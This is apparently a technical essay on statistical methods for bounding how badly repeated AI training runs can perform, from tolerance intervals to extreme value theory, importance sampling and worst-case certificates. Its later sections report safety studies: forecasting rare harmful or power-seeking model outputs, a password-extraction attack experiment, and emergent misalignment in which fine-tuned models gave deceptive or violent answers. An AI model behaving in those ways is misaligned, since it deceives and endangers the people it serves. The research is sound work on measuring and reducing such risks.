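Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for describing how much reinforcement learning agents vary. Their two-sided intervals cover, for example, the middle 90% of agents with 95% confidence. To compute one, the developer finds how many scores the interval can safely leave out. Each run has a 10% chance of falling outside the middle 90%, so the number of runs outside it follows a binomial distribution, and the 5% quantile of that distribution is the number of scores to leave out. The developer then removes half of that number from each end of the sorted scores.

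Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, the algorithm from the PuddleWorld example, 50 times on Mountain Car. With 50 runs, the interval must extend from the lowest score to the highest for 90% coverage, but only from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest for 70% coverage.

The interval from the lowest to the highest of 50 scores covers 90% of runs with 96.6% confidence, but moving either end inwards by one rank cuts the confidence to 88.8%. The formulas that Patterson and colleagues print for the two ranks are off by one at one end or the other, depending on whether the reader counts from zero or one, so the confidence is worth checking directly. With ten runs, even the full range covers 90% of runs with only 26% confidence.

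A developer who cares only about bad runs should set a one-sided lower limit. Covering 90% of runs takes 29 runs with a limit at the lowest score, but 46 with a two-sided interval from the lowest score to the highest. The interval requires more because it leaves out as large a share of runs as a one-sided limit at the second-lowest score, as Kirkpatrick explains in an article with tables for both kinds of limit.

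Patterson and colleagues also compute these intervals separately at each step of training and draw them as a band around the learning curve. The 95% confidence applies to any one step chosen in advance, not to the whole band. An agent inside the band at the end of training may have been far below it earlier.

### The whole distribution

A developer may want to look at the results first and choose a threshold afterwards. This requires a bound that holds for every threshold at once. In the 2024 paper, Vincent and colleagues bound F(x), the true share of runs that score x or less, in terms of the observed share F_n(x):

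F(x) ≤ F_n(x) + ε for all x,

with 95% confidence. They choose ε from the exact distribution of the largest gap between the two curves, which doesn't depend on F when the scores are continuous. A simpler and slightly larger value comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality:

ε = √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n).

For ten runs, the exact ε is 0.37 and the simpler one is 0.39.

They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, after changing the colour of an object or the surroundings. For each task they computed 100 separate bounds, each from 40 attempts, and compared them with the results of 1,000 attempts. Between 91 and 97 of the 100 bounds held, close to the intended 95. The observed shares without the added ε were too optimistic about half the time.

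The added ε is the same at every score, which makes the bound weak in the lower tail. For ten runs, it guarantees that 63% of future runs will reach the lowest observed score, compared with 74% when the developer decides in advance to use that score as the limit. For 100 runs, the figures are 88% and 97%. Reaching 95% coverage this way takes nearly 600 runs instead of 59. The method is therefore more useful for comparing two training processes across their whole range of scores than for setting a single limit on the worst runs.

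### Averages and conditional value at risk

A bound on the whole distribution also gives a bound on the average if the developer knows the lowest possible score. Suppose one run in 10,000 scores −10 million and all the others score 90. The average is about −910, but ten runs will all score 90 about 99.9% of the time. Without a known minimum, the rare score could be low enough to pull the average below any limit computed from those ten runs. A quantile does not have this problem because it depends on how many runs score below it, not how far below it they score.

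Conditional value at risk is also an average, so the same argument applies. In the 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues bound it for costs, where high values are bad. Rewritten for scores, their bound on the average of the worst share p of runs is

CVaR_p ≥ (1/p) [ ε·a + (1/n)(x_(1) + … + x_(j)) + (p − ε − j/n)·x_(j+1) ],

where a is the lowest possible score, x_(i) is the i-th lowest observed score, ε is the DKW value, and j is the largest whole number for which j/n is at most p − ε. The bound treats a share ε of all runs as though they had the lowest possible score, and then fills the rest of the worst share with the lowest scores observed. Setting p = 1 gives a bound on the ordinary mean.

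Suppose scores cannot fall below zero and ten runs all score 90. The lower bound on the mean is (1 − 0.387) × 90, or 55, slightly better than the 51.3 from Hoeffding's inequality. The bound on the average of the worst tenth is above zero only with at least 150 runs. If all runs score 90, it is 12 with 200 runs and 55 with 1,000. Bounding the worst tenth as tightly as the mean takes a hundred times as many runs, because the required number grows with 1/p², where p is the fraction of runs being averaged.

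In simulations with 100 attempts, Vincent and colleagues likewise found that the bounds on the mean and conditional value at risk were somewhat loose, while those on quantiles and failure rates were quite tight. For most training processes, a limit on the failure rate is easier to establish than one on the mean or conditional value at risk.

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, but some rewards have no lower limit and some losses have no upper limit. Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping the score, so that anything worse than a chosen value counts as that value. The bound then applies to the average of the clipped scores, which can look acceptable even if some runs are far worse than the clipping point.

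### When each score is only an estimate

All of these bounds apply to scores as the developer measures them. If every future run is given the same test in the same way, the lowest of 59 measured scores is a valid limit for 95% of future measured scores, with no correction for test noise. A claim about a model's accuracy on all possible questions, or about its average result over random attempts, does need a correction, because a bad model may have scored above the limit by luck.

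Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) solve a problem with the same structure in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They draw n random tasks for one trained system and let it attempt each task many times. They then bound the share of new tasks on which its average result will reach a threshold. For a training process, each training run corresponds to a task, and each test question to an attempt.

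The developer first replaces each run's measured score with a lower limit on its true score, then applies a bound across runs to those limits. Either step can go wrong, so the two have to share the total allowed probability of error, δ. If each of the n lower limits has a probability β of being too high, the chance that any of them is too high is at most nβ, which leaves δ − nβ for the bound across runs.

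Suppose the developer wants 95% coverage with 95% confidence and allots 1 percentage point of the allowed 5% error to measurement. The remaining 4% requires 0.95^n to be at most 0.04, which takes 63 runs instead of 59. Each run's lower limit may then be wrong with probability 0.01/63, or about 1 in 6,300. For a run that answers 900 of 1,000 random questions correctly, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit at this error rate is about 86%, compared with 88% at the usual 95% confidence. The difference is small because the limit falls very slowly as β shrinks. If all 63 limits are above 85%, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will have a true accuracy above 85%.

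Schnitzer and colleagues refine this by allowing a few of the lower limits to be wrong. Let k be the number of limits that fall below the threshold, and let K be the number of remaining limits that have to be correct. With Bin(n, p) as the number of successes in n independent trials of probability p, they solve

P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

for ε, the largest share of new tasks that may fall below the threshold. The left side is the error that remains after allowing for too many wrong limits. The right side is the probability of finding so few bad tasks if a share ε of all tasks were bad. They divide δ by n + 1 so that the user can try every K and keep the best result.

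They tested the scheme on simulated walking and navigating robots, with 50 to 200 tasks and 100 to 1,000 attempts at each. In every case the guaranteed share was below the actual share, and often close to it. They estimated the actual share from ten million attempts per environment.

However, allowing K to be chosen afterwards weakens the guarantee. With the paper's settings of δ = 1%, β = 0.0001 and 200 tasks, the formula guarantees at most about 93% of new tasks, even when every lower limit clears the threshold. Dividing the 1% equally between the two steps, as in the simpler method, guarantees 97.4%, though β has to fall to 0.000025. The simpler method is therefore better when nearly all runs pass.

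The sum nβ is also safer when all runs take the same test, because it bounds the chance of any error however the errors are related. The proof of the refined scheme assumes that the lower limits go wrong independently. If a shared test happens to contain too many easy questions, it raises every model's score at once, and many limits can be wrong together.

Pooling the answers from all runs is invalid because ten models that each answer 1,000 questions produce 10,000 answers but only ten independent training results. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly note that repeated attempts at one task add information about that task but not about how tasks differ.

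### Conditions drawn by the declared rule

These methods assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, but they do assume that the developer drew the training conditions by the declared rule. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the sampling rule and the number of runs before starting. In particular, a developer must not keep adding runs until the results look good. Suppose that 10% of runs fail, and that the developer trains batches of 29 until one contains no failures. A single batch has a 4.7% chance of containing no failures, but there is a 38% chance that at least one of the first ten will. If a report gives no planned number of runs, or an unexplained number such as 37, readers can't rule this out. A developer who wants to stop early can use confidence sequences, limits designed to stay valid whenever the experiment stops.

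Choosing the best of several training recipes causes a similar problem. If ten equally good recipes each get a limit with 95% confidence, and the developer reports only the highest limit, the real confidence is 0.95^10, or 60%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by allowing each recipe's limit an error probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/m), where m is the number of recipes. For ten recipes this is 0.5%, and 95% coverage then takes 103 runs per recipe. A report that describes a search over many recipes but gives a run count and a limit only for the best one may overstate its confidence.

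If all runs share one set of settings tuned in advance, a bound computed from their scores covers new seeds but not retuning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, criticise the common practice of searching for good settings once and then training with them under several seeds. The resulting scores leave out the randomness of the search, so the bound doesn't apply to a team that starts again on a similar problem. Including the search in every run would multiply the computation by the number of settings tried. Instead, Jordan and colleagues declare a distribution of settings and draw from it anew for each run, so every run yields one independent score. Some of the settings will work badly, which will lower the bound.

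### Failed runs that go missing

Suppose that a fifth of training runs crash and the developer leaves them out. The lowest score from 59 completed runs is a lower limit for 95% of completed runs, but for only 76% of all runs started. A method based on ranks doesn't need exact scores for crashed runs, so the developer has no technical reason to leave them out and can rank them last.

Patterson and colleagues contrast this with experiments on rats in water mazes, where researchers commonly exclude animals that perform poorly after several attempts. Biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on such tasks, which gives researchers a reason for the exclusion. Nobody has comparable knowledge about learning algorithms, so dropping their worst runs is not as easy to justify.

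Signs of missing runs include a jump from 3 to 5 in the list of seeds, fewer runs in the results than the computing budget allowed, and averages described as covering "converged" runs. Restarts are harder to detect because a new run replaces the old one, so a complete report gives the number of runs started as well as the number scored.

### Runs that share data

Training runs that use the same data with different seeds count as independent only for a claim about retraining on that data. If the claim also covers new data, the runs are not independent, because the shared data set can make them all succeed or fail together.

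Suppose a developer collects ten data sets and trains with ten seeds on each. If these count as 100 independent runs, the lowest score covers 97% of future runs. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the data, there are only ten independent results, and the lowest score covers only 74%. A safe approach is to pick one run from each data set at random before looking at the scores, and to compute the bound from those ten. The developer can use the other 90 runs to measure how much the seed matters, but not as a substitute for new data sets.

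The same applies to runs that share a base model, and to designs that reuse each seed in several combinations, such as the 625 runs of Dodge and colleagues. Overlapping data sets, such as Sahu and Pandey's subsets of a single batch, cause the same problem but are harder to notice. A reader should therefore count the separately collected data sets and separately trained base models, and use the smallest count that the claim depends on.

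### Future runs from the same process

Even a perfectly drawn sample supports a claim only about the process that produced it. New software, a new data supplier or a longer training schedule can change the outcome distribution. In the 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues calculate how much a bound weakens if the share of runs below any given score rises by at most a stated amount. If it can rise by two percentage points, the lowest score from 59 runs still covers 95% of future runs, but with 83% confidence instead of 95%. To restore 95% confidence, the developer needs a bound that covers 97% of runs under the old process, which takes 99 runs.

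Analysts have to use information from outside the sample to choose a figure for the size of the change, because old runs cannot show how many new failures an untested software version will cause. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this figure may be difficult. A report has this problem when its runs don't match its claim, for example when it uses results from last year's data and library version to support a statement about next year's models.

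Later runs provide a direct check on whether the process has changed. If it hasn't, the next run has a 1 in 60 chance of scoring below the lowest of 59 earlier ones, and the chance that the next two both do so is about 1 in 1,800. Two such scores in a row are therefore strong evidence that the process has changed and that the developer needs a new sample.

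## Estimating failures rarer than the runs can show

Without assumptions about the outcome distribution, setting a limit that covers 999 of every 1,000 training runs takes 2,995 runs at 95% confidence. A developer who can do only 100 runs can try tail extrapolation instead, fitting a curve to the worst scores and extending it to rarer and worse ones. The curves come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods higher than any on record.

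Let t be an error score, for which higher is worse, and let S(t) be the share of runs with an error above t.

### Three shapes of tail

The central limit theorem describes the average of many scores, and extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest. Let M_n be the highest error among n independent runs. It tends to grow with n, so the theory shifts and rescales it to (M_n − b_n)/a_n, with constants chosen for each n. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) sets out the central theorem, due to the mathematician Boris Gnedenko. If the rescaled maximum settles into any distribution other than a single fixed value, that distribution must have the form

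G(x) = exp{−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)},

apart from a further shift or change of scale. The number γ is the shape parameter.

For example, if the tail is exponential, with S(t) = e^(−t), the chance that all n runs have errors below log n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, which is also the limit of the formula as γ goes to 0. Ten times as many runs raise the typical worst error by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the starting number.

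*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes the three possible tails as exponential (the Gumbel family), heavy (the Fréchet family, with γ above 0) and bounded (the Weibull family, with γ below 0). A heavy tail thins out so slowly that very large errors remain fairly common, while a bounded tail ends at a maximum error. A loss may have no maximum, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The tail of an error rate therefore cannot stay heavy indefinitely, though a heavy-tailed curve may still fit it over the range that matters.

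A single maximum uses very little of the data. A second theorem therefore describes all the errors above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the share of these errors that exceed u by more than y is approximately

(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale. This is the generalised Pareto distribution, and for γ = 0 it becomes e^(−y/σ). If a share p of all runs exceeds u, the error that one run in n exceeds is

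u + (σ/γ)[(np)^γ − 1],

or u + σ log(np) when γ = 0.

Suppose that ten of 100 training runs have errors above 6.3% and that σ is 1. The forecast depends heavily on γ.

| Shape parameter γ | Tail | Error exceeded by 1 run in 1,000 | Error exceeded by 1 run in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Bounded | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | Exponential | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| 0.3 | Heavy | 16.2% | 55.8% |

Ten errors are too few to distinguish these tails. The standard error of the usual estimate of γ is about (1 + γ)/√k for k errors above the threshold, or about 0.3 here. The developer can fix γ in advance, which makes the forecast less variable but relies on an assumption in place of the missing data.

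### What must be smooth

The theorem applies only if the rescaled maximum has a limit, which depends on the far end of the distribution. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) reproduces sufficient conditions named after Richard von Mises. The condition for a heavy tail is that the density f(t) is positive at all high errors t and the ratio t·f(t)/S(t) approaches a positive constant as t grows. If S(t) = t^(−3), for example, the ratio is 3 everywhere. For a tail that ends at t₀, the corresponding ratio is (t₀ − t)·f(t)/S(t). Both conditions require the tail to thin out regularly all the way to its end.

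Most common continuous distributions have a limit of this kind, but *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (2023) points out that many discrete ones do not. For whole-number scores to have one, S(t + 1)/S(t) must approach 1. If the score is the number of tasks a model fails, and each additional failure is half as likely as the last, the ratio is always one half, and the distribution of the highest count never settles into a smooth curve, however large the batch. Accuracy on a fixed test is also discrete. Its steps are usually small enough to ignore on a test of 10,000 pictures, where each is 0.01 percentage points, but not on a test of 20 questions, where each is 5 points.

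The highest error also has no usable limiting distribution when runs have a nonzero chance of reaching the maximum possible error, as *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) explains. If 2% of runs produce a model that gets everything wrong, the highest error in a large batch will almost certainly be 100%, leaving no tail to extrapolate.

A distribution with a failure cluster can still meet all of these conditions. In the earlier example of two normal clusters, with successes near 90 and failures near 20, the density is smooth everywhere and the worst of n runs approaches a Gumbel distribution. But that distribution describes the far edge of the failure cluster, and it becomes accurate only when batches contain many failures. The theorem doesn't give the number of runs this requires. A developer whose runs have all succeeded would be fitting the lower edge of the success cluster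 instead.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to a finished model to try to predict how dangerous the worst of these later queries would be.

For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour, even if the model nearly always refuses. They convert p to a score,

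t = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then assume a Gumbel tail. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, S(t) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(t − μ)/β). At high scores ε is tiny and S(t) is almost equal to it, so log S(t) is close to a straight line:

log S(t) = at + b, with a negative.

The method ranks the scores, estimates S at each of the ten highest from its rank, and fits the line to those ten points by least squares. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and the forecast is

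Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the algebra gives a plus.) The last step converts Q(n) back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. For most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. They split the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and made forecasts for four models.

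Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the highest probability in the deployment set. Among forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% did. The average miss across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

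The Gumbel-tail method still did better than a normal curve fitted to all the test scores. The normal curve's forecasts missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail forecasts. Most test scores provide little information about the extreme ones, so a curve that has to fit the middle of the distribution can be inaccurate in the tail. Larger test sets also improved the Gumbel-tail forecasts much more than the normal curve's.

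The method also worked on milder behaviour. With 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, the researchers forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a particular kind of answer, such as one that increases its own power. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve.

These experiments varied the inputs to finished models, not the training runs, so using the method on training runs requires also assuming that the errors of retrained models have the same kind of tail. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with how a language model's loss falls as training grows and partly by their results, but neither is evidence about repeated training. Their queries on each topic also came from one model given a single set of instructions, which probably made the queries fairly uniform, whereas training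 runs can split into groups. Test noise can also distort the worst observed scores.

### An example with 100 training runs

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and sorts them by error. The method assigns the i-th highest error a survival share of i/101, so the worst run is at about 1% and the tenth-worst at about 10%. The line through the top ten is

log S(t) = 4 − t.

This gives a = −1 and b = 4. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and adding b gives 10.9, so the method forecasts that one run in 1,000 will have an error above 10.9%. On the same line, the 1-in-100 error is 8.6%, so the forecast is only a little worse than what the developer has already seen.

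Suppose the runs also include a failure cluster, which makes up 0.5% of them and always has an error of 80%. The chance that none of the developer's 100 runs falls in the cluster is 0.995^100, or 61%. In that case the developer gets the same line and the same forecast, but the true 1-in-1,000 error is 80%, because one run in 200 fails. The forecast is about 69 percentage points too low. The line gives S(80) as e^(−76), far less than one in a trillion.

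About 30% of the time, the 100 runs include exactly one failure. If the other scores lie where the original line puts them, the top ten are one error of 80% and nine between about 6.4% and 8.6%. A least-squares line through these points forecasts a 1-in-1,000 error of about 175%, which is impossible. A straight line cannot describe both the failures and the other runs, so the forecast is useless whether it is too low or too high. The developer can at least see that something is wrong when the sample includes a failure.

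Plotting the sorted errors against log S shows whether the top ten fall roughly on a straight line, though no plot can reveal a group missing from the sample. A stronger check is to take small random samples from a large earlier batch of runs and use each one to forecast the worst error in the rest. Picard trained 10,000 classifiers, so one could repeatedly draw 100 of them and forecast the worst of the other 9,900. This would test the tail's shape for one small system and could catch failures as rare as one in a few thousand.

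### Three sources of forecast error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why such forecasts go wrong. It too studies the inputs to a finished system, but its analysis assumes only that the scores are independent and come from one distribution, so it also applies to training runs.

They measure how far into the tail a score lies by its depth, y = −log S. One run in 1,000 reaches a depth of 6.9. Let q(y) be the score at depth y, which is a straight line if the tail is exponential. The forecast error is then approximately

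forecast − highest new score = T + C − G.

T is the rank term, C is the curvature term, and G is the occupancy term, which accounts for a missed group.

The rank term is the error that remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. It arises because the developer doesn't know the true depth of any observed score and estimates it from the score's rank. The worst of 100 runs has an average depth of 5.19, but the method places it at log 101, or 4.62. The highest scores therefore look less rare than they are, and the fitted line rises too steeply towards higher scores.

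The way Jones and colleagues fit the line adds to this. They predict depth from score and then solve for score. The resulting slope is the one they would get by predicting score from depth, divided by the squared correlation between the two. A squared correlation is at most 1, so any scatter in the points makes the line steeper and raises forecasts for depths beyond the observed data.

On average, the rank term therefore makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. In the training example, if the true tail is exactly log S(t) = 4 − t, Schwarzer and Niekum's formula gives an average forecast of about 12.3% over many batches of 100 runs, instead of 10.9%. But an individual forecast could easily be too low, because the rank term varies so much. In one of their experiments, its standard deviation was about three times its average. They also warn against treating the average excess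 as a safety margin, because its size depends on how many scores the line uses and how far it extends. They derive corrections that remove the average excess, such as reading the line at a slightly shallower depth.

The curvature term appears when the tail bends, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. For a normal curve, the forecast is too high, which errs on the side of safety. A line through the curve's 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 points reaches 3.37 standard deviations at 1 in 1,000, where the correct value is 3.09. A heavy tail makes the forecast too low. In the table above, an exponential forecast of 10.9% would be more than five points too low if γ were 0.3.

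The occupancy term appears when the observed runs contain no member of a rare group but the future runs do. It is never negative, and the formula subtracts it, so it can only make the forecast too low. In the training example, it accounts for nearly all of the 69-point error. Unlike the rank term, it doesn't shrink when the points are placed or fitted better, because they contain no information about the missing group.

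Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. Forecasts in the 2025 study were more often too high, possibly because its queries were uniform, while real prompts cover many topics and styles.

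A change in the process between observation and use adds another source of error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. A small software update that leaves the average score unchanged can therefore invalidate a 1-in-1,000 forecast.

### Training a system to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum then asked whether they could train the model so that the forecast became accurate. They randomly split a set of inputs into a small observed part and a large future part, made the forecast from the observed part, and used its squared error on the future part as the training loss. This loss could also reward a model for becoming more dangerous, so their main method blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score. In an early run without this safeguard and with a single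 fixed split, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure on new tests rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

In the first main experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion weights had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Most of the prompts were moderately hard, but 0.32% were attacks optimised against that model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while the 891 future prompts usually contained at least one, so the original forecast was too low. The researchers trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Their training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, correcting the forecast with a formula, or doing both reduced it by a factor of less than six. Their method and the training to leak less both lowered the highest leak probability by about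 40 orders of magnitude.

The second experiment used an agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. Samples of 96 grids usually had none of these, but the 1,920 future grids almost always had some. The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better results cut it by a factor of 15. Correcting each forecast with a formula as well raised these factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. The agent's worst shortfall on new grids fell to less than a third of what it had been.

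The researchers built both tasks around a rare group they knew about and could include in training. They also trained on many full-sized sets of future inputs. For a training process, the equivalent would be thousands of runs from each of many similar processes, and a developer with that many runs could count the failures directly. But the experiments suggest that it is more practical to change the process so that fewer runs fall into a separate group than to look for a better curve.

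### A law for the best runs

Extrapolation has a firmer basis for the best results than for the worst. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, studied random search, in which a developer trains models with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best. They derived the distribution of the best scores from the shape of the loss near its lowest point.

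Let g(x) be the average loss with settings x, and let y* be its lowest value, reached at x*. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so for nearby settings

g(x) ≈ y* + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*),

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The settings with a loss below y fill an ellipsoid around x*. Its width in each direction that matters grows with √(y − y*), so if d directions matter, its volume grows with (y − y*)^(d/2). Random search covers such a small region almost evenly, so the share of runs with a loss below y is also proportional to (y − y*)^(d/2). With d = 4, halving the distance to the best possible loss makes such runs four times as rare.

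This is a bounded tail with a shape parameter of −2/d, but here the shape is derived rather than just fitted to ten points. Lourie and colleagues add normally distributed noise to account for the seed and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution. They trained 1,024 models on each of three tasks, and the distribution closely matched the best 34% to 57% of the scores. With 48 runs, it gave useful confidence bands for how much further search would improve the result, while bands that assumed no shape became uninformative after eight runs.

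The derivation doesn't work for the worst scores. As the search continues, the runs that could improve on the best one all lie in a shrinking region around x*, where the quadratic formula becomes more accurate. The worst runs have no such common centre. They may lie at the edge of the allowed range, where the slope need not be zero, or in several separate regions where training breaks down for different reasons. The loss may jump at the border of such a region, so that no smooth formula describes it. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work that found a fractal-like border between settings at which a network trains and settings at which it fails.

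Their own measurements support this. They chose eight settings of an image classifier, ranging from among the worst to the best, and retrained each 128 times with new seeds. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst setting. The spread was almost constant from the third-worst setting upwards, but larger below it. The argument has even less support when only the seed varies, because seed 18 is not close to seed 17 in any useful sense.

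Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same law to language models of different sizes. As the models grew, the effective number of settings, d, fell towards one, and the share of settings that gave nearly the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. So good settings are easier to find for larger models, but these results do not measure how bad the remaining settings are. Even for good runs, the researchers could not consistently model how the whole loss surface changes with size, so they treat each size separately.

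### Sampling rare failures more often

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a small probability without extrapolating. The developer deliberately draws more runs from conditions in which failure is likely, then gives each of those runs less weight. Let p(c) be the probability of conditions c under the declared rule, and q(c) their probability under the rule actually used. With h(c) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k runs is

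(1/k) Σ h(c_i) · p(c_i)/q(c_i).

Suppose the declared rule draws a learning rate from a range, and half of the runs in the top 1% of the range fail, while no others do. The failure rate is then 0.5%. In 100 ordinary runs, the developer expects 0.5 failures, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.7 percentage points. If the developer instead draws half the runs from the top 1%, about 25 of them fail. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, the probability of drawing from the top 1% under the declared rule divided by the probability used here. The estimate is therefore 25 × 0.02/100 = 0.5%, and its standard error falls to about 0.09 points. Matching that standard error with ordinary sampling would take more than 6,000 runs.

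*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers sampled answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to give harmful ones, then weighted the answers to reflect their probabilities under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

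They also used these estimates to predict the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds a given probability of harm, using the same formula as for the lowest of n runs. The researchers had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and the estimates from 30% of these 7,725 questions predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But the split was random, so almost every request had versions in both parts, and the 70% could hardly include a group of questions that the 30% had missed.

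The weights are correct only if q(c) is above zero wherever the declared rule can produce a failure. If some runs also fail at very low learning rates, and the developer never samples those rates, the estimate will converge to the wrong value. More runs will reduce its standard error and make it look more reliable.

Concentrating runs on known failures makes unknown ones harder to find. Suppose a second group of failures, again 0.5% of all runs under the declared rule, lies somewhere outside the top 1% of learning rates. The developer in the example draws only about 50 runs from that region, and these have about a 78% chance of missing the group, compared with 61% for 100 runs drawn under the declared rule. Developers usually can't concentrate runs on risky seeds, because they can't tell in advance which seeds are likely to fail.

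The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling. The probability would be much higher if the features tended to occur together. The center reported in 2024 that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. The approach also starts from the weights of a finished model, so applying it to future training runs would require a similar analysis of how training produces those weights.

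## Searching for the worst conditions and proving that none is worse

Some requirements must hold under every condition in the declared set, even those that random sampling would almost never draw. To check such a requirement, a developer needs to know the minimum performance over the set. Searching for bad conditions gives an upper bound on this minimum, and a mathematical proof gives a lower bound.

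Call the true minimum m. If a developer trains under some permitted conditions and the model scores u, then m is at most u. If a proof establishes that no permitted conditions lead to a score below ℓ, then m is at least ℓ. Together these give

ℓ ≤ m ≤ u.

A certificate is a proof that accuracy stays above some level under all the training conditions considered. Suppose a search finds a model with 72% accuracy and a certificate guarantees at least 60%. The training process fails a requirement of 75%, because the model found falls short of it, and meets a requirement of 55%, because the certificate guarantees more than that. A requirement of 65% stays undecided until a further search finds a model below 65% or a tighter proof rules one out.

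Neither limit has a coverage or a confidence level. A searcher picks conditions because they look dangerous, so the share of bad runs in a search does not estimate how often bad runs occur in normal retraining. A certificate holds for every condition in the set, so even a rare cluster of failures cannot make it wrong.

The worst score found may be partly test noise, so the developer should retest that model on new items.

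### Misalignment after fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained models under conditions likely to produce a serious failure. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes could make it broadly misaligned, so that it gave deceptive or violent answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this result and then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on the same kind of code. They used two seeds for all but one of the open models and saved each model at several points during training. They tried a lower learning rate only on GPT-4o.

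Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model rated every answer from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if its average rating was significantly lower than that of a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one seed. The table shows how many points lower these five models scored than their copies.

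| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise that only two models were consistently misaligned. For a worst-case claim, the relevant count is five models, because a single bad run shows that a process can produce one. With 23 comparisons, a few significant results could be flukes, but six of the seven significant gaps remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

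Two seeds provide very little information about how often misalignment happens. If both runs of a model stay aligned, as they did for six of the models, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 78%. If both fail, the lower limit is 22%. If only one fails, the limits are 2.5% and 97.5%. Each limit has 95% confidence.

The split into one-seed and two-seed cases also exaggerates the difference between the seeds. The gap of 0.99 for Llama-3.1-70B just missed significance (p = 0.051). The gap of 1.34 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not significant, although it was larger than either gap for Qwen3-235B. Seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models. This may be chance, but there could be a shared cause if the seed put the examples in the same order for every model.

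Stopping training early removed most of the measured harm. For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest saved version without a significant gap. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the coding task. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two 75% and 87%.

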